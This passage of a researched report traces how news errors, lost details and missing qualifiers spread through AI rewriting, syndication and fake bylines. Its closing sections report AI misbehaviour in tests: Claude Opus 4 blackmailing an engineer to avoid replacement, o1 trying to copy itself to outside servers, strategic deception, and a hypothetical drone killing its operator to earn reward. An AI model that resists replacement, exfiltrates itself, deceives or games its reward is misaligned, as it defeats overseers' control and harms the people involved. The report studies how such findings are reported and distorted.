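Coverage remained more varied than the human original throughout. When the program replaced 10% of articles in each round, 28% of the collection was AI text by the end and similarity had fallen to 0.814. At 25% a round, the AI share reached 57% and similarity fell to 0.806. At 50% a round, similarity fell to 0.809 after the first round and then rose to 0.821, by which time the model had written 88% of the articles.

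Similarity partly recovered because DeepSeek's articles were more like each other than like the human ones. Much of the variety came from the contrast between the two kinds of writing, which faded as human articles disappeared. Pairs in which both articles came from the model grew from 23% to 77% of all pairs. Similarity might have kept rising after the third round, but the simulation stopped there, and it covered one model, one instruction and one run at each rate.

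### Names and numbers that went missing

The similarity score would improve if a model left things out unpredictably, so the researchers also measured how much detail the articles lost. They used software to list the named entities (specific people, organisations and places) and numbers in each article. Rewrites of single articles lost 24% to 30% of the source's named entities and 10% to 14% of its numbers. Combined articles lost 34% to 38% of named entities and 21% to 28% of numbers.

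Journalists also cut things, so these losses need to be compared with theirs. The researchers took 1,700 Ritzau stories that a Danish outlet had adapted and had DeepSeek rewrite the same agency text for the same outlet.

| Missing from the new version | Journalist | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Numbers | 11.3% | 14.8% |

The model dropped names at more than twice the journalists' rate but kept numbers nearly as well as they did. Lack of space doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek's articles in the main simulation were longer than the journalists' and still contained fewer names.

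The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the journalists could change as little as they liked, while DeepSeek was told to restructure the text. The software also counted a name as lost unless the exact string appeared in the new version, so "Frederiksen" would not match "Mette Frederiksen". A model that rewrites every sentence probably triggers more such false losses. Instructions to preserve facts or edit lightly reduced the losses but also added the least variety. Across the nine setups of each type, those that made coverage most varied tended to omit the most names and numbers.

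Models also added names that did not appear in the source, and these made up between 12% and 27% of the named entities in their articles. Some may have been correct background and others hallucinations, but the researchers did not check the articles against the facts.

A small loss matters more if it recurs. Suppose an agency story contains 100 names and is rewritten three times, and each rewrite drops names at the rate in the table.

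| After | Journalists keep | DeepSeek keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 88 | 75 |
| Two rewrites | 78 | 56 |
| Three rewrites | 69 | 42 |

The calculation multiplies 0.882 by itself for the journalists and 0.746 by itself for the model. It assumes that every rewrite drops the same proportion of names, which nobody measured. The real losses could be smaller, because the names kept in the first rewrite are probably the central ones, which a later rewrite is less likely to drop.

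All three models also wrote more positively than the journalists, by 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations. A shift that small would be hard to notice in one article, but it pushes coverage in the same positive direction as the company announcements that much AI news relies on.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation's most important simplification is that it chose each source article at random, whereas editors copy from well-known outlets and from stories that are already doing well. When GPT-4o rewrote the same article for different outlets, the average similarity between versions was 0.93, far above the 0.77 for articles by different journalists. If most outlets rewrote the same front-page story, coverage could therefore become more alike even where the simulation produced variety. Johansen and Baumann acknowledge that a preference for prominent sources might reverse their result.

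The simulation also kept the list of events fixed. The models rewrote what Danish newsrooms had decided to cover in 2022, so the results can't show whether AI tools would lead editors to drop a local court case in favour of a story that twenty other sites already have. In the simulation, every AI article replaced a human one, whereas many of the new AI-run sites only add articles.

Removing the agency copy made coverage less uniform, but it also left fewer articles and outlets on each topic, which weakens the comparison between the two starting points. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the topics that appear in both sets, the effects still ran in opposite directions. However, the gain in variety was smaller, and with one of the other scoring networks it nearly vanished for two of the three models.

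### The broken telephone

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested far more than three rounds of rewriting in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, named after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. They had models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They used 150 texts from each of three collections, including BBC news articles from 2024.

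One of the articles began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. After two rounds, the story was still roughly right, though the slabs had become one slab. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that ended in an explosion.

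To measure such changes, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, break each version into separate claims and check them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports. With Llama, it fell about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French, and with Mistral, more than five times as fast. Results for German and Dutch were similar to those for French. Mohamed and colleagues think that languages distant from English, or rare in a model's training data, cause more distortion.

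Longer routes lowered the score the most. When each round went through both French and Thai, and the program picked one of the two models at random for each step, the score fell to 0.063 after ten rounds, meaning only about one claim in sixteen still matched the original. After 100 rounds it was 0.04. Adding Chinese and German to the route lowered the tenth-round score to 0.054.

The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers said that limited computing power had kept them from testing larger ones. The models were also weak translators of Thai by the standards of late 2026, and no news story goes through 100 translations, so the results are more useful for showing what increases or reduces distortion. With the setting that controls randomness near zero, accuracy when translating through French dipped slightly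 in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, also reduced distortion.

Rewriting distorted articles even without translation. The researchers also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English and told them to preserve the full meaning. The wording changed quickly and the facts more slowly, but factual accuracy was still declining at the hundredth round.

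### Tests with newer models

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a similar relay with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city that plans to renovate three libraries, and marked 26 details in it. Each copy of the model received the previous copy's text and an instruction to pass on "the important parts". They ran the 100-step relay 100 times.

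On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, or 34%. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money usually did. Quotations, percentages and hedges, such as a warning that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared within one to three steps in half of the relays.

The instruction partly explains these losses, since a model told to pass on the important parts will leave out the others. But repeated summarising seems to reduce a story to a core that later steps preserve, rather than removing names and facts at a constant rate. If each step had removed a quarter of what remained, almost nothing would have survived 20 steps, yet about a third lasted for 100.

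The relay also evened out how confident texts sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored their confidence from 0 to 10. After the relay, the gap between the most and least confident versions shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. Cautious versions became firmer, and overconfident ones became more moderate. A model might therefore tone down a boastful press release but make a careful research summary sound more certain than its writers intended.

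About 200 people took part in each follow-up survey. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Only 1% of the second group could name the councillor who had opposed the plan. They noticed that the text was less informative. In the sweetener survey, however, readers rated the relayed versions as more credible and trustworthy than the originals. Because these findings concern different texts, they don't show that losing facts makes readers trust an article more.

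*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports a broader test of 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. Each model made a demanding change, such as splitting a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, and then had to undo it, which would restore the original exactly if done perfectly. Software compared the result with the original after each of ten such pairs of edits.

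| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

The last three, which were among the best models available in spring 2026, lost about a quarter of a document's content on average after 20 edits. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Danish simulation, did far worse. Newer models would therefore probably drop fewer names from a news story than those in the simulation. But Laban and colleagues also found that the remaining errors were few but severe, and that models handled computer code much better than ordinary prose or company earnings statements. Such errors are hard for an editor to catch because most of the text is right. Rewriting a news article is easier than splitting and rebuilding a ledger, so the percentages do not carry over to newsrooms.

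### When the model chooses what to mention

A model rewriting a source article is limited by what the article contains. It is much less constrained when an editor asks for story ideas, an angle or a paragraph of background, so its own tendencies matter more. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied those tendencies in *Narrowing the Horizon* by asking models for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 phrasings, 50 times each.

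One study compared eight families of openly available models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Post-training narrowed the answers in all eight. In the larger models, it multiplied the odds of mentioning renewable energy by about 45. If a raw model mentioned it in 5% of answers, for example, that increase would raise the share to about 70%. Mentions of political and social change and of alternative economic systems became much rarer.

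The same thing happened when the researchers asked about poverty and homelessness. The answers mentioned universal basic income and job retraining more often, and reform of landlords' powers and of pensions less often.

Models from different companies seem to share many of these preferences. Peter and colleagues tested small, fast versions of four commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, and most followed the same pattern, though they brought up carbon pricing and nuclear power more often. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Wright and colleagues, in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. If reporters at competing papers all ask a chatbot how to approach a climate story, they may well get similar ideas, and their articles could share a viewpoint even if they have no sentence or source in common.

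A narrower list isn't always worse, because post-training is partly meant to remove the irrelevant and sometimes toxic answers that raw models produce. The questions also mattered, since many asked for a single best solution in one sentence, which leaves little room for minority views. Asking the commercial models to brainstorm a wide range of solutions before answering recovered some of the variety. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically on climate questions, stayed closest to the range of the raw models. The study did not test models with documents to consult, which a newsroom tool would usually have.

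## How one error spreads to many outlets

An outlet that republishes someone else's story also republishes its mistakes. Sharing a source does not necessarily increase the total number of errors, but it can cause more outlets to make the same error at once, which makes the error harder for readers to notice.

### Twenty outlets and one fact

Suppose 20 outlets report the size of a fine, and any reporter who looks into it has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If every outlet sends its own reporter, an average of 0.4 outlets (20 × 0.02) will publish the wrong figure. If all 20 reprint one agency story by an equally accurate reporter, the average is still 0.4, because there is a 2% chance that all 20 are wrong and a 98% chance that none are. Either way, someone who reads a single outlet has a 2% chance of seeing the wrong figure.

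If 20 outlets each use their own reporter, at least one gets the fine wrong 33% of the time, but usually only one does. Three or more get it wrong 0.7% of the time, and all 20 would get it wrong about once in 10³⁴ stories. If they all run the same agency story instead, all 20 get the fine wrong 2% of the time.

This difference matters to anyone who checks a fact in a second paper. If separate reporters wrote the two stories, both papers are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 of cases, or one in 2,500, and they would probably print different wrong figures. Far more often (3.9% of the time), one is right and the other wrong, so the reader sees a conflict and can look further. If both papers ran the same agency story, both are wrong in one case out of 50, and their figures always match. Agreement between papers is therefore good evidence when they reported separately, but no evidence when they share an agency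 story. Readers often cannot tell whether a story is shared, since some papers never credit the agency.

An agency may well be more accurate than its clients. If it got only 1% of fines wrong, the average number of wrong outlets would fall to 0.2, and people who read one paper would be better off. But a reader who compares two papers would be as well protected as with separate reporters only if the agency's error rate were 0.04% or lower, a fiftieth of the outlets' own. In practice, few stories would get 20 separate reporters.

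### Adding a language model

Now suppose that each outlet has a language model rewrite the agency story, and that each rewrite has a 3% chance of changing the fine. The 3% is invented, and the real rate will depend on the model, the instructions and the text. An outlet's version is right only if both the agency and the model got it right, so its chance of being wrong is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%

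The effect on the whole group of outlets depends on where the rewriting happens.

| How the 20 outlets get the story | Average number wrong | At least one wrong | All 20 wrong | Two given papers both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporters | 0.4 | 33% | Practically never | 0.04% |
| One agency story, reprinted | 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One agency story, which each outlet rewrites separately | 0.99 | 47% | 2% | 2.1% |
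| One agency story, which a model rewrites once for everybody | 0.99 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

When each outlet rewrites the story with the model, the model's errors differ from version to version. A reader can catch them by comparing versions, because most still give the correct fine. The agency's own error remains in all 20 versions, and because their wording now differs, they look more like separate reports than reprints did. When a supplier runs the story through the model before sending it out, every client gets the model's errors as well as the agency's.

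Real rewriting probably falls between the last two rows. Outlets may use the same model with similar instructions, and a model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it again. In the Danish simulation, GPT-4o's versions of the same article were very similar. The calculation also doesn't account for models dropping or flagging a wrong figure.

Errors also build up when one site rewrites another's rewrite. With the same invented rates, three rewrites in a row raise the chance of misreporting the fine to 10.6%.

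The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes a site that could easily spread another outlet's error. We News covers more than 100 Canadian cities with invented reporters, whom it openly labels as AI-generated. The detection company Originality.ai examined just over 200 articles bylined "Geneviève Tremblay", one of these reporters, and its chief executive said they were rewritten stories from other newsrooms, including CTV, the Montreal Gazette and CBC. The Canadian Press discovered that We News had drawn on its stories too. If CBC misstated a fine, We News would probably repeat the mistake, and a reader who looked at both sites would take the second report as confirmation.

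### The "Heat Index" supplement

In May 2025 two large American newspapers recommended the same ten non-existent novels. Their reading list was part of a summer supplement called "Heat Index", which The Philadelphia Inquirer published on 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May. Both papers had licensed it from King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. King Features also distributes the comic strip "Blondie", political columns and household advice (Bauder, 2025, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*).

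The list had 15 titles. Five were real, including Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*. The other ten were made up but attributed to real authors, such as Isabel Allende and that year's Pulitzer winner, Percival Everett, and came with plot summaries and reasons to read them. The list credited Andy Weir, for example, with *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller about an AI system that becomes conscious and secretly influences world events. Min Jin Lee had to announce that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and did not plan to write it.

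The supplement's author, a Chicago freelancer named Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI for research and had not checked the result. PEN America (2025), a writers' organisation, describes similar problems on other pages. An article about hammocks cited sources that 404 Media, which broke the story, could not verify, and one about food trends quoted a Cornell University anthropologist who was not in the university's staff directory.

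At least four people or teams could have caught the invented books by searching for the titles, which would have taken a few minutes.

| Step | Who could have checked | Why nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Buscaglia | He said he tried to vet AI material but had missed this list entirely |
| Syndication | An editor at King Features | The company banned AI-written material, and Buscaglia had not disclosed his; it is unclear who was supposed to edit him |
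| Chicago | An editor at the Sun-Times | The paper assumed that a supplier owned by a newspaper publisher had already edited the section |
| Philadelphia | An editor at the Inquirer | Its newsroom had no part in producing syndicated features |

Harrison Dupré's *Journalists at Chicago Newspaper “Deeply Disturbed” That “Disaster” AI Slop Was Printed* quotes the owner's spokesperson as saying that the Sun-Times did not usually review such sections. The paper's union said its members had not known about this one. So the people best able to spot a fake novel never saw the page. According to PEN America, the paper had also lost 20% of its staff to a buyout offer two months earlier, but a policy of not reviewing supplements would have let the list through even with a full staff.

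The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years. King Features had been reliable, but comics and puzzles contain few facts that could be wrong. The Inquirer seems to have extended the same trust to a reading list without anybody asking how carefully King Features checked facts.

Comparing the two newspapers would only have seemed to confirm the list, since both printed it. The Chicago readers who first raised the alarm discovered that the books did not exist by checking outside the news. This kind of check is easy for book titles but much harder for, say, an unnamed official's remark.

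The language model also changed the kind of mistake. A tired freelancer working without AI might misspell a title or copy last year's list, but would be very unlikely to invent ten novels and describe their plots. An editor could have noticed the freelancer's errors at a glance, but the invented entries read like any others on a summer reading list.

It is unclear how many papers ran the supplement. King Features told AP that only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had used it, but according to PEN America, the company said a "handful" of papers besides the Sun-Times had run it. The number could have been far higher, because a syndicator makes its product for as many clients as will pay. Harrison Dupré recalls that her magazine, Futurism, found in 2024 that AdVon Commerce had supplied AI-made articles to dozens of publishers, including Sports Illustrated and The Miami Herald, under the names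 of invented writers with AI-generated portraits. Some of the publishers said they had not known.

### Publication as a reference

Buscaglia was a real person, but an invented writer who gets past one editor can use the published article to persuade the next. Editors usually check what an unfamiliar freelancer has published before, reasonably assuming that another editor has already dealt with the writer.

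The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) withdrew an article by "Daniel Robson" after it could not resolve doubts about the writer's identity. The doubts began when a Turkish editor who had been offered Robson's work asked the magazine's editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, to vouch for him. Perreaux realised he couldn't. He told The Canadian Press that his heart sank when he heard Robson had refused a video call. When he reread the correspondence and the material Robson had sent, he found signs of AI writing.

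Kestler-D'Amours (2026), in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*, reported that several sites had removed Robson's work. Türkiye Today, the Turkish editor's own outlet, concluded in *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) that the persona seemed intended to attack Moroccan dissidents and that Robson had dealt with the Canadian publications almost entirely by email.

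A rough calculation shows how much an earlier article helps a fake writer. Suppose the writer approaches five editors, and an editor who investigates spots the fake 60% of the time. If all five investigate independently, the chance that all five accept the writer is 0.4⁵, or 1%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the remaining editors treat that one publication as proof of identity, the writer can return to them with it and get into all five outlets.

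Economists call this an information cascade. Each person sensibly follows the choices of others, so later choices add no new information. An editor can reasonably rely on a freelancer's earlier publications, since most freelancers with published work are real and few editors have time to interview every contributor. This works less well now that a language model can write a fluent article, a biography and a polite covering letter in minutes. Perreaux called AI an "accelerant" and considered the human deception behind Robson the bigger part of the story.

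The Turkish editor stopped the error from spreading further by asking Perreaux what he knew about Robson instead of relying on the published article. In other cases, the writer's payment details have exposed the problem. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, recounts how the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column and became suspicious only when the author's invoice carried a different name. Wired had caught the supposed freelancer "Margaux Blanchard" in the same way a year earlier. Payment details may not expose writers who want influence rather than a fee, because they may never send an invoice.

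Even an article by a real freelancer can contain interviews that never happened. In *Journalist Caught Publishing Fake Articles Generated by AI*, Tangermann quotes someone who was featured in one such article but denied speaking to the reporter or saying the words attributed to them. An editor reviewing a portfolio full of well-known interviewees would have to contact one of them to find this out.

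### Planted articles

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI described a much larger use of invented writers in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In an operation OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", people in Iran made up seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names.

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission guidelines, then asked how well the draft met them. They approved the suggested changes and had the model write an email to the editor. Several of the "journalists" had social media profiles, and ChatGPT wrote a professional biography for one of them, "Michael Harrison". An editor who searched for the name could find earlier articles, a life story and several accounts that seemed to support one another. Because all of these came from the same operators,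 an editor comparing them would face the same shared-source problem as a reader comparing news outlets.

At least one article reached a newspaper through a trusted supplier, as the "Heat Index" supplement did. A column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran, came to the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, through an organisation called PeaceVoice. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column was thoughtful and right for his readers. He did not verify the author's identity because PeaceVoice had sent the paper material for years. PeaceVoice said it had not known of the deception and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

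According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), "Hoskins" also posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Adlerstein's paper could have stopped its column by checking the writer, but anyone can publish in that section without prior review by staff. NPR also cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the British-based Middle East Monitor.

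A successful placement brought the operators readers they could not get on their own. Their comments on social media received a few likes each, many from the operation's own accounts. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 on its six-level scale for the reach of such campaigns and the comments only 2. One outlet that shared the articles had almost two million Facebook followers. Follower counts are a poor measure of how many people read an article and don't show whether any changed their minds, so the rating is better evidence that the operators got past editors than that they persuaded the public.

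Unlike journalists working from published articles, OpenAI could see the operators' instructions. It still could not say who was behind the accounts, but thought they resembled a company that runs influence campaigns for paying clients.

Fake journalists predate language models. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* mentions "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian influence campaign in 2017. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago Iranian operators would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

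Mina points out that an article can legitimately criticise American or Israeli policy while hiding who prepared it, and that readers were misled about who was speaking but not necessarily about the claims. An editor who had checked every fact in such a column might still have published it. Part of the harm is that readers misjudge how many people hold an opinion. A Floridian who saw similar warnings from Hoskins, "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Noah Lamington" would think they came from three independent Western commentators, when one group of operators in Iran was behind them all.

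The same OpenAI report describes a Russian operation whose operators used ChatGPT to draft internal reports. In these, they claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Polish civilians. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event, which did take place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland. Some of the operators' other claims were false, but published coverage supports this one. A Polish editor could have confirmed that the school event happened without discovering that the request for it was fraudulent.

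A fake reporter can also approach real sources. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published by Model Republic in April 2026, describes how a "Michael Chen" emailed the AI policy group Encode for comment on a Tennessee bill. Chen wrote from a generic address and offered only a written exchange, and web searches found no one by that name connected with his publication, The Wire by Acutus. The article describes the site as AI-generated and hostile to critics of the AI industry. It also alleges, based on the site's links to a consulting firm, that a political fund tied to OpenAI pays for the site. If Encode had replied, its real quotation would have made Chen's story look like ordinary reporting.

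### How fast errors and corrections travel

Outlets copy agency stories so quickly that an agency has little time to correct an error before it spreads. In the Dutch political news that Welbers and colleagues examined, half of the online copies of agency items appeared within 12 minutes. An agency that noticed a mistake after 15 minutes would therefore be too late for more than half of the copies, and would depend on each client to correct its page. Some of AP's clients never corrected their copies of the false Netflix story from 2015.

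Slower publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the extra time to catch errors. The Inquirer listed the invented books three days before the Sun-Times did, and nobody stopped the second printing, although the supplement may have gone to press well before it appeared. Both papers later removed the supplement from their digital editions.

Warnings about fake writers also reach editors unevenly. Meta found the name "Michael Harrison" in March 2026, when it shut down an Iranian influence campaign, and OpenAI had banned all the "Bogus Bylines" accounts by August, but the latest article OpenAI found dates from October. An outlet may have published an old submission late, or the operators may have switched to another model. When OpenAI's report came out, Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, but the Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR published its story.

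These cases give a few dates, but not the rate at which outlets correct copied errors. Cagé and colleagues and Welbers and colleagues timed the spread of stories, not of corrections, so their figures don't measure how many outlets eventually fix their copies of a wrong story, or how long they take. Researchers could measure both by taking stories an agency has corrected and saving each client's page at regular intervals, before and after the correction. AI rewriting would make the copies harder to count, because software often misses reworded ones. It also makes corrections harder to deliver, because an agency can notify its clients but has no list of the sites that used a model to rewrite a client's version.

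## How reports of AI risks lose their qualifiers

An article about an AI risk can mislead readers without containing anything false if it leaves out the conditions under which the finding holds. For a test of a language model, four qualifiers matter most: whether the events were simulated, which version of the model the researchers tested, how often it behaved in the reported way, and what they compared it with. Each can disappear at a different point between the research and the headline.

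| Step | Text | What the writer dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A pre-release version of Model B, told to win at any cost, deleted a log file in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The older Model A did so in 28. | Nothing |
| Summary of the paper | Model B, told to win at any cost, deleted a log file in 30% of simulated runs. | The version and the comparison |
| Company post | Under extreme instructions, Model B sometimes deleted a log file in a simulation. | The number |
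| Agency story | In a test, Model B deleted a log file to hide what it had done. | The instructions (and the writer added a motive) |
| Rewrite | Model B deleted a log file to hide what it had done. | The test |
| Headline | AI is learning to cover its tracks | The model |

Every writer could defend the change as ordinary shortening, except for the added motive. But the headline suggests that AI systems are getting worse, and the experiment found almost no difference between the two models. Writers can easily cut this comparison because it takes a second sentence, but without it readers can't tell whether the result is news.

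Language models can also drop qualifiers. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chain of 100 summaries, hedges were among the first details to disappear. But the best-known false report about an AI risk began when a person misspoke.

### The drone simulation that never happened

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a conference on air combat in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described training a drone in simulation to destroy missile sites, with a human operator who could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator who kept forbidding strikes. Once the trainers had taught it that killing the operator cost points, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton was illustrating a real difficulty in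 AI training, that a system rewarded for one measurable result may achieve it in a way its designers never wanted.

Two of the Society's writers, Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, covered the talk in three paragraphs of a long conference summary, published on 26 May. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* reports that hardly anybody noticed the passage until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it, many without mentioning a simulation, and that newsrooms around the world had the story by the next day. Channel 4 found that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and that the colonel's talk was the only source for the claim.

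Charles Davis and Paul Squire of the website Insider asked the Air Force about it. A spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, replied that the Air Force had not run any such simulation. On 2 June the Society added a notice to its summary in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

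When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), it could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run or find out where the thought experiment came from. The Air Force had an obvious reason to deny the story, but the only witness has withdrawn his account, and nobody has produced other evidence for it.

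Straight Arrow News reproduces 49 headlines about the drone from the aggregator Ground News. Only 14 signal denial or doubt. Of the other 35 headlines, 27 describe the events as simulated or virtual, so most editors kept the qualifier they had received. The missing qualifier was "hypothetical", which Hamilton had left out of his talk. An editor who compared a draft with the Society's summary would have found the draft accurate, and only a call to the Air Force or Hamilton could have exposed the mistake.

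Some outlets may have changed their headlines after these 49 were collected. But the denial seems not to have spread well between languages. Of the dozen or so listed outlets publishing in languages other than English, only Italy's Il Post cast doubt on the story in its headline.

The Guardian's article exists in at least three versions. The first reported that a drone killed its operator in a simulated test, with no quotation marks around "killed." The Guardian (2023) then described a "virtual test" and put "kill" in quotation marks, and its final headline reported the Air Force's denial. These changes did not reach copies of the article. RNA News, which had taken the opening lines from a feed, kept the first version.

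Rewriters also added errors. *US military drone controlled by AI kills operator during simulation*, from the North Macedonian newspaper Sloboden Pečat, is also based on the first version of the Guardian's article. In its English text, the drone's instructions include attacking anyone who interferes, so the drone follows orders instead of misreading its task.

Pawar's *AI-controlled US Air Force Drone Kills Its Operator During Simulated Test* reversed a quotation. Hamilton had said that the operator would at times tell the drone "not to kill that threat", but the article quotes him as saying that the operator would "occasionally instruct it to eliminate that threat". As a result, the drone in Pawar's account kills its operator for giving an order that would earn it points. The article has no denial either.

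Articles that included a denial often placed it far from the headline. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* quotes Stefanek's denial in full near the end, but its headline describes a death in a real exercise. Some outlets got the denial third-hand. Al Arabiya English's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) credits it to the Guardian, which got it from Insider.

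Social media lagged further behind. In the PolitiFact fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, Tuquero (2023) rated as false an Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day the Society added its notice. A few weeks after the story broke, Sandboxx concluded that people had mostly ignored the correction. This was one writer's impression, and nobody seems to have counted how many readers saw each version.

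### Blackmail at a fictional company

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document on how it had tested the model. In one test, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the assistant, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

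Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable but sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

The same few pages qualify the finding. The model strongly preferred ethical means of survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers designed the scenario to leave it only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. Earlier Claude models also chose blackmail in some runs, though less often. Anthropic described such behaviour as difficult to elicit and apparently absent from more ordinary situations, and judged that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk. Anthropic has reason to be reassuring about its own product, but its description of the test gives reporters enough detail to judge the result for themselves.

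Some early reports kept some of the qualifiers. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* opened with "testing of its new system" and described the model as "sometimes" willing to take harmful actions, though its headline mentioned neither the test nor the frequency. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described the model's "ability" to blackmail people when it faced shutdown. That is a weaker claim than the 84% figure, which measures how often the model resorted to blackmail in one scenario.

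PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* kept the 84% in its headline but left out the fictional company and the two choices. The headline also quotes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems, that Claude "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model" it had studied. The finding concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4, and in most of the tests Apollo instructed the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic had not repeated the tests on the released model but believed it now behaved roughly like other models already in use.

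On 23 June, Fortune (2025) described a "highly engineered experiment" at a fictional company, so a careful account was easy to find when Agence France-Presse sent its clients a feature by Thomas Urbain six days later. Fortune (2025) published that feature in full. The feature's second paragraph describes how Claude 4, under threat of "being unplugged", blackmailed an engineer and threatened to reveal an affair.

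Three other sites rewrote the AFP story: The Pen PK in Pakistan (*AI Is Learning to Lie, Scheme—and Threaten Its Creators*), The Vibes in Malaysia (*AI now lying, scheming and even threatening their creators*, 2025), and BGR in the United States (*AI Has Started Lashing Out When Threatened By Humans*).

| Detail | Anthropic | AFP | The Pen PK | The Vibes | BGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4 | "Claude 4" | "Claude 4" | "Claude 4" | "Claude 4" |
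| Engineer | A character at a fictional company | "an engineer" | "an engineer" | "an engineer" | "an engineer" |
| Model's choices | Blackmail or replacement | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Frequency | 84% of runs in one variant | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Earlier models | Also used blackmail, less often | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Extreme tests | "difficult to elicit" | Deception "only emerges" in them | "typically" surfaces in them | "only emerges" in them | Models "only tend to" do it in them |

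Nobody working only from the AFP story could have restored the details AFP left out, so the first five rows look the same in all three rewrites despite their different wording.

The name "Claude 4" covers two models that Anthropic released together, Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran most of its tests only on Opus 4, and Sonnet 4 did substantially better on the tests it was given. AFP also reported the blackmail alongside a claim that OpenAI's o1 had tried to copy itself to outside servers. OpenAI's system card for o1 put such attempts at 2% of runs in Apollo's test, so AFP described an 84% result for blackmail and a 2% result for copying in much the same terms.

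AFP's one general qualifier appears in the tenth paragraph, after the blackmail, the race between companies and the views of two experts. The Vibes cut several paragraphs above it, which moved it up, so a shorter version can serve readers better than a longer one. Fortune simply added "during stress-testing scenarios" to AFP's headline. The Jakarta Post ran Urbain (2025) under the usual headline, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, and did not mention a test in the headline or the summary below it.

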